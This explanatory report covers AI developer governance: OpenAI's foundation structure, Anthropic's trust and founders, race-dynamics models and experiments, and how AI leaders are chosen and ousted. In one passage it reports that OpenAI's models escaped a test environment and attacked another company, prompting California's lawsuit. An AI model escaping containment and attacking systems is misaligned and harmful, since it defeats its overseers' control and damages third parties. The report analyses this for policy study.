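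On paper, OpenAI's board must ignore shareholders' financial interests when it decides about safety, whereas an ordinary board may consider public safety only as a means of making money. Delaware law allows any company to change its directors' duties in its certificate of incorporation, within limits that courts have not fully settled. Alphabet or Meta could therefore probably adopt a similar rule without becoming a public benefit corporation.

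A weakness of the rule is that the mission can also justify haste. A director could vote for an early release without thinking about profit if he believes that humanity will be better off if OpenAI reaches powerful AI before its rivals. He could also argue that the mission needs money. Nobody could easily tell whether he was following the rule or getting around it.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, points out in its *Sept. 2026 update* (2026) that OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security. The group found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee the business. The two boards also have mostly the same members. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is also critical of the company,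 counts him and Kolter as the only two of the Foundation's 11 board members who do not also sit on the business's board.

But the committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back. He did not say how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so his testimony doesn't show what would happen if a delay were very expensive.

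California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the business on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. He relied on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These laws apply to any business, whatever its certificate says about its mission. Bonta wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. If Bonta wins, the threat of similar suits could influence other developers more than their own rules do, since a public official can sue on behalf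 of people who own no shares.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Its board must balance that purpose with shareholders' interests, even on questions of safety. Its certificate of incorporation therefore gives safety less formal priority than OpenAI's does, and Anthropic relies more on who chooses its directors.

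The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to have five independent trustees, holds a special share that carries votes but no right to profits. According to the Associated Press account in Boston 25 News, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and the ordinary shareholders and founders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. News reports usually say that the trust elects four directors, but in a dispute with the founders it could be sure of only three votes. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, the trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to work through the directors it elects.

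Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders on those matters. Google and Amazon, both major investors in Anthropic, hold shares without general voting rights. The founders' share will lapse once most of them have gone. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slow any attempt by an outsider to take over the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned such terms to be more responsive to shareholders.

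The founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust if all seven founders agree and a majority of the shareholders' votes are in favor, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Requiring unanimity protects the trust, because one founder who thinks the others are being reckless can keep it in place. It would not help if commercial pressure had changed all seven founders' minds.

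Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion in a private sale, and the market valued it at more than $1 trillion. The Straits Times reported that the company had warned investors that its structure might lead to decisions that go against their financial interests, even in the long run, and reduce the value of their shares. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that Anthropic misled them about its priorities, but it doesn't oblige the company to make any such decision.

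### Founder control at other developers

Most of the other large American developers have ordinary company purposes, but their founders hold an unusual amount of power. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares in its parent company, Alphabet, that carry ten votes each and give them about half the total. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, concentrated power in Musk's hands when it listed in 2026. Musk founded xAI as a PBC in 2023, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status in 2024, apparently without a public announcement. The people who control a PBC can therefore end that status when they want to.

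Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic's founders in the same tradition. The table shows how the arrangements differ.

| Developer | Who has the most power over the board | What directors must consider when safety is costly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Only the mission |
| Anthropic | The founders and the trust | Shareholders, people affected and the public benefit |
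| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shareholders |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Shareholders |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | Shareholders |

### Whether the structures will hold when safety is expensive

The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque thinks these differences have mattered little. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve any tension in favour of their financial interests, mainly because AI is so expensive to develop. If companies with such different rules behave alike, the rules probably don't drive their behaviour. But "any tension" is too strong, given the delays Kolter described. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", according to its own *People must remain in control of the future*. The company did not give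 a figure.

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, expects trouble from inside Anthropic. He told NPR that if the trust wanted to hold back a model for a few months of tests, the founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trust. He also expects the share price to fall after a costly safety decision, which would give investors a reason to press the company. His first concern may be slightly overstated. According to thezvi, the votes employees get through their special class of shares depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the staff with the most power to help overrule the trust have given up part of their own gain. But they may still want as much money as possible to give away.

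Gadinis is more hopeful, though he agrees that the trust's power is limited. It cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors. But he thinks a public listing could help, because investors ask questions and companies answer them to earn trust. He also credits the agreement between the trust and the founders with helping Anthropic delay the general release of Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. He added that the company felt it was ahead of its rivals at the time. A company that is behind loses more by waiting, so the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in that position.

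Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries more about judgment than about voting rights. She thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. She doubts that people in Silicon Valley will ask the right questions about whether their work is good for humanity, since they are convinced that it is. She also thinks competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions could tempt American developers to loosen their own. If she is right, a board could follow every procedure and still fail to serve the public, because its members would sincerely mistake the company's success for the public's benefit.

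Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered such doubts on the day of the listing by promising to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. He also said that the company would not give in to business or political pressure. The safe harbour would protect him and his fellow directors if they kept that promise, but shareholders could not easily force them to keep it.

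### Where the pressure comes from

The law leaves directors so much freedom that most of the pressure to hurry must come from elsewhere, most likely from share prices, pay and the need for capital. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion needs to raise $100 billion by selling new shares. The new investors would own about 9% of it. If the company first announces a long safety delay and its value falls to $600 billion, they would get about 14% for the same $100 billion. An employee who holds $1 million in shares would lose $400,000 and might look for another job. The company would face both the extra dilution and the risk of losing staff even if its founders held an unbreakable majority of the votes.

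Pay also gives leaders a personal interest in a high share price. Amodei earned nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options. He and the other founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, which reduces this interest but doesn't remove it. The earlier finding that investment grows more slowly when executives' shares are about to vest suggests that such interests can affect decisions.

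Legal duty still matters in a few situations. It can force the directors of an ordinary company to accept the highest bid once they have decided to sell. A cautious lawyer may also persuade a board that it has less freedom than it does, and executives can use the supposed duty as an excuse for what they already wanted to do. But changing the duty alone, for example by making every AI developer a public benefit corporation, would not change the cost of capital or the value of employees' shares.

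Founder control removes one source of pressure, because dissatisfied shareholders cannot replace the board or sell control of the company. This makes the founder's character matter more. A chief executive whom investors can dismiss has to behave much as they want, whether he is kind or callous. A founder with most of the votes can keep his job whether he delays a dangerous product for a year or ignores warnings about it for ten. Zuckerberg was free to grant the shareholder requests on children's safety that Meta resisted. Premise 3, that leaders low in empathy choose differently from others in the same post, therefore matters most at companies like these. A reckless founder could act alone at Meta, but at Anthropic he would need three of the other six to agree with him, which reduces the danger of relying on one person.

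## Why competitors may cut safety even when their leaders care

A founder who controls his company's votes can ignore his shareholders, but he cannot stop a rival from releasing a better product first. If he expects caution to let a rival take the lead, he may accept risks that he would refuse if he were the only developer. This *race dynamic* requires neither callous leaders nor impatient shareholders, which makes it the best argument that competition, rather than character, determines how carefully companies develop AI. But in simple models of a race, leaders' concern for strangers can change the outcome, mainly when rival leaders share that concern and expect each other to act on it.

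### A model of the race

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between zero and some maximum, and chooses its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with skill of 1.5 and precautions of 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a team with skill of 1.2 and precautions of 0.4, which scores 0.8.

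From then on, only the winner's precautions matter. If the winner chose a precaution level of 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working safely and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on the teams' *enmity*. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, but thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

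A team that takes slightly fewer precautions is more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely when it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each team's precautions equal the maximum skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1.

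In the model, a team has more reason to cut precautions when it has more rivals. A small cut adds the same amount to its chance of winning whether it has one rival or four. But a team with four rivals would otherwise win only a fifth of the time, compared with half the time against one rival, so the extra danger would ruin fewer of its wins. The table shows the chance of disaster when the maximum skill is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

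| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages show that more teams and more enmity both increase the danger. More information usually increases the danger too, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured the skill or enmity of real developers in these units.

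However, adding teams makes the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than taking risks. The winner is then more likely to be a team skilled enough to win while being careful.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports the related argument that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. But with fewer developers, each leader would have more power, so a reckless one could do more damage.

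Enmity partly depends on empathy, which the model does not include. A leader who fears a disaster for humanity's sake, and cares much less about who wins, has low enmity. Another leader may care about humanity just as much but believe that her rival would use powerful AI to oppress people. Her enmity is high, and in the model she takes as many risks as someone who simply hates losing. Concern for humanity can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what leaders think of their rivals.

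### An invented race between two labs

An example with invented numbers shows how leaders' concern for strangers interacts with competition. Two AI labs each choose to be careful or fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. The chance of disaster is 2% if the winner was careful and 10% if it was fast. In a disaster, each lab loses an amount L, whichever lab caused it.

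If both labs are careful, each can expect half the prize minus 2% of L, or 50 − 0.02L. If both are fast, each can expect 50 − 0.10L. If only one is fast, the chance of disaster is 8.4% (80% of 10% plus 20% of 2%). The fast lab can then expect 80 − 0.084L and the careful one 20 − 0.084L. The table shows what a lab can expect when L is 300.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 44 | −5.2 |
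| Lab is fast | 54.8 | 20 |

Each lab does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and can expect 20 each, although each could expect 44 if both were careful.

A larger L changes this. Against a careful rival, going fast adds 30 to a lab's expected winnings but raises the chance of disaster by 6.4 percentage points, so it stops being worthwhile once L exceeds 469 (30 divided by 0.064). Against a fast rival, being careful lowers expected winnings by the same 30 but reduces the chance of disaster by only 1.6 points, so it is worthwhile only if L exceeds 1,875. Between 469 and 1,875, each lab does best by copying the other, so it is stable for both to be careful or for both to go fast. Above 1,875, each lab does best by being careful, whatever its rival does.

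Suppose a disaster causes losses of 300 to each lab and 10,000 to other people. Each leader gives other people's losses a weight of *a*, so L = 300 + *a* × 10,000. A leader with a weight of 0 ignores those losses, and one with a weight of 1 counts them as fully as her own lab's. Caring doesn't change a leader's choice unless *a* exceeds 0.017. Above 0.158, she is careful whatever she expects her rival to do. Between those values, her choice depends on how confident she is that her rival will be careful.

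| Weight on others' losses (*a*) | L | How sure the leader must be that her rival will be careful before she is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | She goes fast even if she is certain |
| 0.02 | 500 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 800 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 1,300 | 15% |
| 0.20 | 2,300 | She is careful whatever her rival does |

Replacing a ruthless chief executive with a caring woman, as in the earlier thought experiment, may reduce the risk only a little here, or not at all. Suppose her weight is 0.10 and her rival's is 0. She knows he will go fast, so she does too, and the chance of disaster stays at 10%. If her weight were 0.20, she would be careful anyway, but the chance would fall only to 8.4%, because her rival would usually win. If both leaders had a weight of 0.10 and trusted each other, it would fall to 2%.

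Callous leaders could be dangerous even if companies don't favour them, because one indifferent leader can push a caring rival to go fast. Suppose 10% of potential leaders have very little empathy and five labs choose their leaders without regard to it. The chance that at least one lab gets such a leader is 41%. If selection raised the share to 12%, roughly what the magazine survey's correlation for coldheartedness implied, the chance would be 47%, so most of this danger would exist without any selection for low empathy.

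Leaders' beliefs about the danger also matter. If a leader thinks that going fast raises the chance of disaster only from 2% to 3%, caring about strangers starts to matter when she weights their losses at 0.345 times her own lab's. She would have to weight them at about 1.5 times her lab's to be careful regardless of what her rival did. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many start-ups. A race makes this worse, because the leader who most underestimates the danger has the least reason to slow down.

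If the harm to other people from a disaster were 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the two thresholds for *a* would fall to 0.00017 and 0.0016, and almost any concern for strangers would be enough. A leader who says AI could kill everyone but races anyway may therefore still care about other people. She may think her own lab's speed adds very little to the danger, or that a rival's victory would be worse.

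### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race, using data from 338 people recruited online. Each played a company competing against one other. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and also gave a larger immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

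Players who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, for players who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for players who had chosen it half the time.

In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect far less in the 90% version (about 7 each) and the 60% version (about 27), but slightly more in the 10% version (about 61).

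The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People were no more careful in the 90% version than in the 60% version, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played. They chose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10% version, which the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. In their main analysis, players had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Each choice also depended on everything earlier in the race, so the data can't show that one player's move caused the other's.

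The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and that result was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe, if anything, slightly more often than those who were behind.

The experiment is also a poor test of leaders' concern for others. Only the players could lose anything, so callous and caring players had the same reasons to be safe. The results suggest that people take avoidable risks in a race even when they alone bear the consequences, at least when the stakes are a few pounds. Other contest experiments reviewed in the paper found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize.

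Han had already developed mathematical models of AI races with other researchers. Like Armstrong's model, they suggest that the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer even though it makes harm more likely. Later versions explore how regulation and other incentives change this. But many of these models left out players who respond to a rival's last move, so Fernández Domingos and Han built one with four strategies:

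- always choose Safe;
- always choose Unsafe;
- start with Safe, then copy the rival's last move;
- start with Unsafe, then copy the rival's last move.

Players in the model tend to switch to strategies that earn more. When that tendency is strong, players mostly settle on always choosing Unsafe if the maximum risk is 10%, starting with Unsafe and then copying if it is 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying if it is 90%. This matches the invented example, where a leader's best choice often depends on what her rival does.

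However, the model fits the experiment best when earnings have little influence on which strategy players choose. At that setting, a player comparing his strategy with one that earns 50 units more would switch 62% of the time, and he would switch 50% of the time if he ignored earnings. This suggests that much of people's behavior in the experiment was close to random.

### What expert assessments say

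The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats competition as a market failure, alongside externalities and unclear liability. A company that delays a model for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Governments may face a similar choice if they think other countries are moving faster.

The report says only that companies "may" face a trade-off between speed and safety. It calls the evidence that developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term "limited", but its discussion of market failures does not rate the evidence that competition reduces safety. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was a little firmer, saying that developers face strong competitive pressure, which can make them less thorough in reducing risks.

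Many specialists worry about competition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, showing them one another's answers between rounds. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Losses above $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, so the figure does not estimate the chance that AI kills a large number of people.

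The experts also considered what would happen if companies and governments took practical precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but competition was not one of them. They therefore seem to think policy can reduce the danger from a race, although these figures only summarize their opinions.

### Why caution might still pay

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cite the race experiment but warn that competition does not always make development less safe. Liability, cooperation between developers and the value of reliable products can all change how competition affects safety.

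Customers may pay for reliability. A bank does not want an AI system that leaks its clients' records, so a lab that rushes could lose business. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *ai arms race* similarly objected to Armstrong's model that an AI system has to be safe in at least some respects to be useful.

Suppose that customers' preference for reliable products cuts a fast lab's chance of beating a careful one from 80% to 60%. The threshold for L then falls from 469 to 208, below the 300 that each lab would lose in a disaster. Even leaders who ignored harm to strangers would then be careful if they expected their rivals to be careful too.

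But, as with gentle commerce, customers reward only the kinds of safety they notice and that affect them. The bank would pay to protect its records but has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

Liability could substitute for leaders' concern for other people. If the lab that causes a disaster in the original example also had to pay damages of 154, or about 1.5% of the harm to other people, mutual care would become stable even between leaders who ignore strangers. With damages of 548, or about 5.5%, each lab would be careful whatever its rival did. But 548 is more than five times the prize, and a lab may be unable to pay that much. Bengio and colleagues also note that harm from AI can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that developers, application builders and users may share responsibility for it. A leader who expects to escape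 blame will give the damages less weight.

Reputational damage is a less precise punishment. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, and expects such an accident to damage the whole AI industry's reputation. That gives every lab some reason to be careful, but a careful lab can also suffer for a rival's mistake. In the example, both labs likewise lose 300 in a disaster, and that is not enough to stop them from racing.

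On a more optimistic view, competition can spread caution and raise safety standards. Anthropic's leaders call this a "race to the top". If one developer adopts a safeguard and still does well, customers and prospective employees may ask its rivals to adopt it too, and regulators may learn that it is practical.

In the two-lab example, this works if one lab can commit to being careful before the other chooses, and L is at least 469 for both. The second lab sees that its rival is careful and does best by being careful too. If L is only 300 for the second lab, it goes fast and usually wins, and the first lab's example achieves very little. A race to the top therefore depends on rivals having a reason to follow, such as concern for strangers, demanding customers or fear of lawsuits.

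The first lab's caution also has to be visible. This is consistent with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, which is about knowing how skilled rivals are, not how careful they are. Outside inspectors could confirm a lab's precautions without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough.

The race experiment offers some support for the optimistic view, since players were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had. Developers have also copied one another's rules. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, although the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the measures they require. Publishing a framework costs much less than delaying a product, so these documents are weak evidence that rivals would match an expensive precaution.

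Developers could also agree to be careful together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that they test each other's models, share accident reports and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. American competition law may discourage this, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel restricting supply. The possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies even if the case would fail in court, so Felstead wants lawmakers and regulators to clarify which kinds of cooperation are legal.

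How much legal clarity would help depends on the size of L. When L is between 469 and 1,875, the labs need only a way to reassure each other, so permission to talk and to inspect each other's work might be enough. When L is 300, each lab gains 10.8 by breaking a promise to be careful, so the agreement would also need a penalty larger than 10.8 and someone able to collect it.

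## Who comes to lead AI companies, who stays and who leaves

No published study appears to have measured empathy in the leaders of AI companies, so premise 1, that people low in empathy reach leading posts more often, has not been tested directly in this industry. The available evidence covers how these leaders got their posts, how OpenAI's chief executive lost his and regained it within days, and which employees left. It suggests that a leader's position depends heavily on people who can withdraw their money or work. Worried employees leave, but some very worried people have stayed.

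### Judging leaders from a distance

A psychologist needs a chief executive's cooperation to measure his empathic concern, or at least the help of people who know him well. Researchers who have neither rely on his public words. *Top-Down Influence?* (2022) trained a program to predict chief executives' Myers-Briggs types, such as introvert or extravert, from transcripts of their speech. The program learned from crowd-sourced ratings, so it can at best reproduce the public's impression of an executive. Myers-Briggs types also don't measure empathy. Fortune (2024) describes a study that scored executives' narcissism from their LinkedIn profiles, which assistants may have written.

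The warmth of people's language is a poor guide to what they feel. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people wrote supportive messages to a partner who described a problem. Language models rated how empathetic the messages were, and the ratings were unrelated to how empathetic the writers considered themselves. Readers of a layoff memo may therefore be unable to tell from its tone how much the chief executive who wrote it cares about the people losing their jobs.

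Even a fairly accurate judge would be wrong about most of the executives he labeled psychopaths. Suppose 4% of 1,000 executives are psychopaths, as in Babiak's corporate sample, and a judge who reads their interviews correctly classifies 80% of the psychopaths and 80% of the others. He will identify 32 of the 40 psychopaths but also mislabel 192 of the other 960 executives, so six out of seven of the people he labels psychopaths will not be.

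The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to offer a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined. Other writers are less careful. *Understanding Our People at Scale* (2020) calls the late Steve Jobs a corporate psychopath, citing a biography. In IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership, questions whether AI leaders are psychologically fit for their role. His evidence includes an old magazine quotation about storing supplies for a disaster, but someone who stores antibiotics and gas masks may care only about his own survival or may take catastrophes more seriously than most people. Watkins also suggests assessing AI leaders much as the American military assesses people who control nuclear weapons, which would at least involve trained psychologists meeting the people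 they assess.

### Founders and the people who back them

Most accounts of how callous people rise rely on a slight bias at each promotion, which fits AI companies badly because many of their leaders were founders. Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all founded or co-founded the businesses that made them prominent, and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI. Sundar Pichai, who rose through Google to run it, is an exception.

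Founders also go through selection, but by colleagues and investors instead of managers. A founder has to want to start a company, persuade colleagues to follow, and raise money several times. A small bias among investors could compound over several funding rounds, as a bias among managers could over five promotions. But later investors can look at sales and products, so they rely less on their impression of the founder.

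*The impact of founder personalities on startup success* covered 21,187 start-ups and found that successful founders differed from the general population mainly in being more drawn to novelty, less modest and more active. Low modesty is not the same as indifference to colleagues' welfare. The successful founders fell into six personality types, so there was no typical founder.

*Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* notes that earlier research found only modest links between broad personality traits and business success. Its scale separated successful founders from corporate managers and aspiring entrepreneurs much more sharply, with gaps of 0.83 to 1.77 standard deviations. But the researchers based the scale on successful founders' own stories, and success may have changed how founders see themselves.

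None of this shows what investors reward, because a company can succeed or fail for reasons its investors did not foresee. Watkins thinks confidence and a willingness to take large risks help founders attract money. *The impact of the big five personality variables on self-employment survival* cites earlier work that treats the ability to build trusting relationships as key to winning venture capital. Both could be true, but we can infer little about empathic concern from either, because a manipulative founder can also win an investor's trust over a few meetings. A better test would compare founders whom investors funded with similar founders they rejected.

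Fellow founders can matter as much as investors in deciding who leads an AI company. Altman and Musk both wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive in its early years, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, report Altman's testimony that Musk at first wanted total control of any for-profit company and promised to give some up later, which Altman doubted he would do. Musk's lawsuit instead alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, betrayed the charitable mission Musk had paid for. In Altman's account, the founders were deciding how much power one person should have, not judging Musk's concern for others.

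### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that a review had found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. The announcement gave no example. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who owned no shares in the company.

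The board had expected Brockman to stay after he lost the chairmanship, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers were leaving too. One was Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the risks of AI, so not everyone who worked on risk sided with the board.

Within days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and other investors pushed for his return. Many employees had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

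The letter is weak evidence that staff trusted Altman, because employees could also have had a financial reason to sign it. For example, a hypothetical employee holds shares worth $1 million at the planned price. She thinks they have an 80% chance of becoming worthless if Altman stays out, but only a 10% chance if he returns. Her shares are then worth $200,000 on average without him and $900,000 with him, so signing makes sense for her even if she believes the board's statement. Other employees may have signed because they liked him or thought the board had treated him unfairly.

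Testimony in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 showed that two of Altman's most senior colleagues had wanted him back despite serious complaints about him. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying", according to CBS News. He said he later signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he wanted to save the company. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive. But she wanted him to remain chief executive because she feared OpenAI would collapse, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports.

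Murati also said Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no. Toner testified that the board had acted because of a pattern in Altman's behaviour, rather than a single cause. The pattern concerned his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

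Altman rejected this picture of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court, and he called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer asked him about the testimony of Murati and other former colleagues, he repeatedly answered that he had not seen it, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been candid. Several witnesses also had interests of their own, including Murati, who now runs a competing company, and Altman, who was defending his job.

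The episode shows more about who selects the leader of an AI company than about empathy. Four directors with no need to please investors had the formal power to choose, but employees and investors could destroy the company by leaving, and they overruled the board. The testimony does not measure anyone's empathy, and the board did not accuse Altman of lacking it.

The same threat would protect any leader whom staff and investors consider indispensable, whatever his character. It would probably protect him less if his caution had reduced the value of staff and investors' shares. A board that dismissed a chief executive for delaying a profitable model might face no revolt. Shared ownership can therefore favour leaders who keep the share price high, even if nobody involved prefers a callous leader.

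### How departures change the people who remain

A company's staff can become less worried about AI without anybody changing their mind. *Understanding Our People at Scale* cites a theory called attraction-selection-attrition, which holds that people join organisations that suit them, are hired by people who find them suitable, and leave if they don't fit, so the staff become more alike over time. The LinkedIn study that Fortune describes may be an example. In it, chief executives who seemed narcissistic tended to hire senior managers who also seemed narcissistic.

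Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers. Of these, 200 think AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other 800 put the chance at 5%. Each year, 30% of the worried group and 10% of the others leave. The table shows the company after three years.

| | Worried researchers | Other researchers | Worried share | Average estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 20% | 10% |
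| After three years, with no hiring | 69 | 583 | 11% | 7.6% |
| After three years, if recruits resembling the original staff replace everyone who leaves | 127 | 873 | 13% | 8.2% |

Whether these departures change the company's decisions depends on who left. If researchers voted on each release, the worried group would have been outvoted even before anyone left. But if any senior safety researcher could block a release, losing one of them might matter more than losing a hundred junior colleagues.

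Worry about AI is also different from empathy. A researcher may leave because she thinks disaster is likely, while an equally empathetic colleague stays because he thinks it is unlikely. Departures could therefore make a company's remaining staff less cautious on average without making them less empathetic.

### Three groups of leavers

The most important group is Anthropic's seven founders. They left OpenAI to build a company that gave clearer priority to safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. If the theory is right, their departure should have left OpenAI with a staff that was less worried on average, and Anthropic's staff should have been more worried than OpenAI's.

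Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published his series of posts in Turkish. He thought Anthropic was racing anyway, because its staff believed that nobody else would act responsibly. This is one man's impression, after only four months at Anthropic. If he is right, bringing worried people together in one company changed what its staff believed much more than it changed whether the company raced.

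In 2024, OpenAI lost several people who worked on the long-term dangers of AI. Sutskever and Jan Leike had led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike said safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. William Saunders, another safety researcher, compared the company to the Titanic. NDTV attributes Sutskever's departure to disagreements about safety research, but he said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI under Altman and his colleagues.

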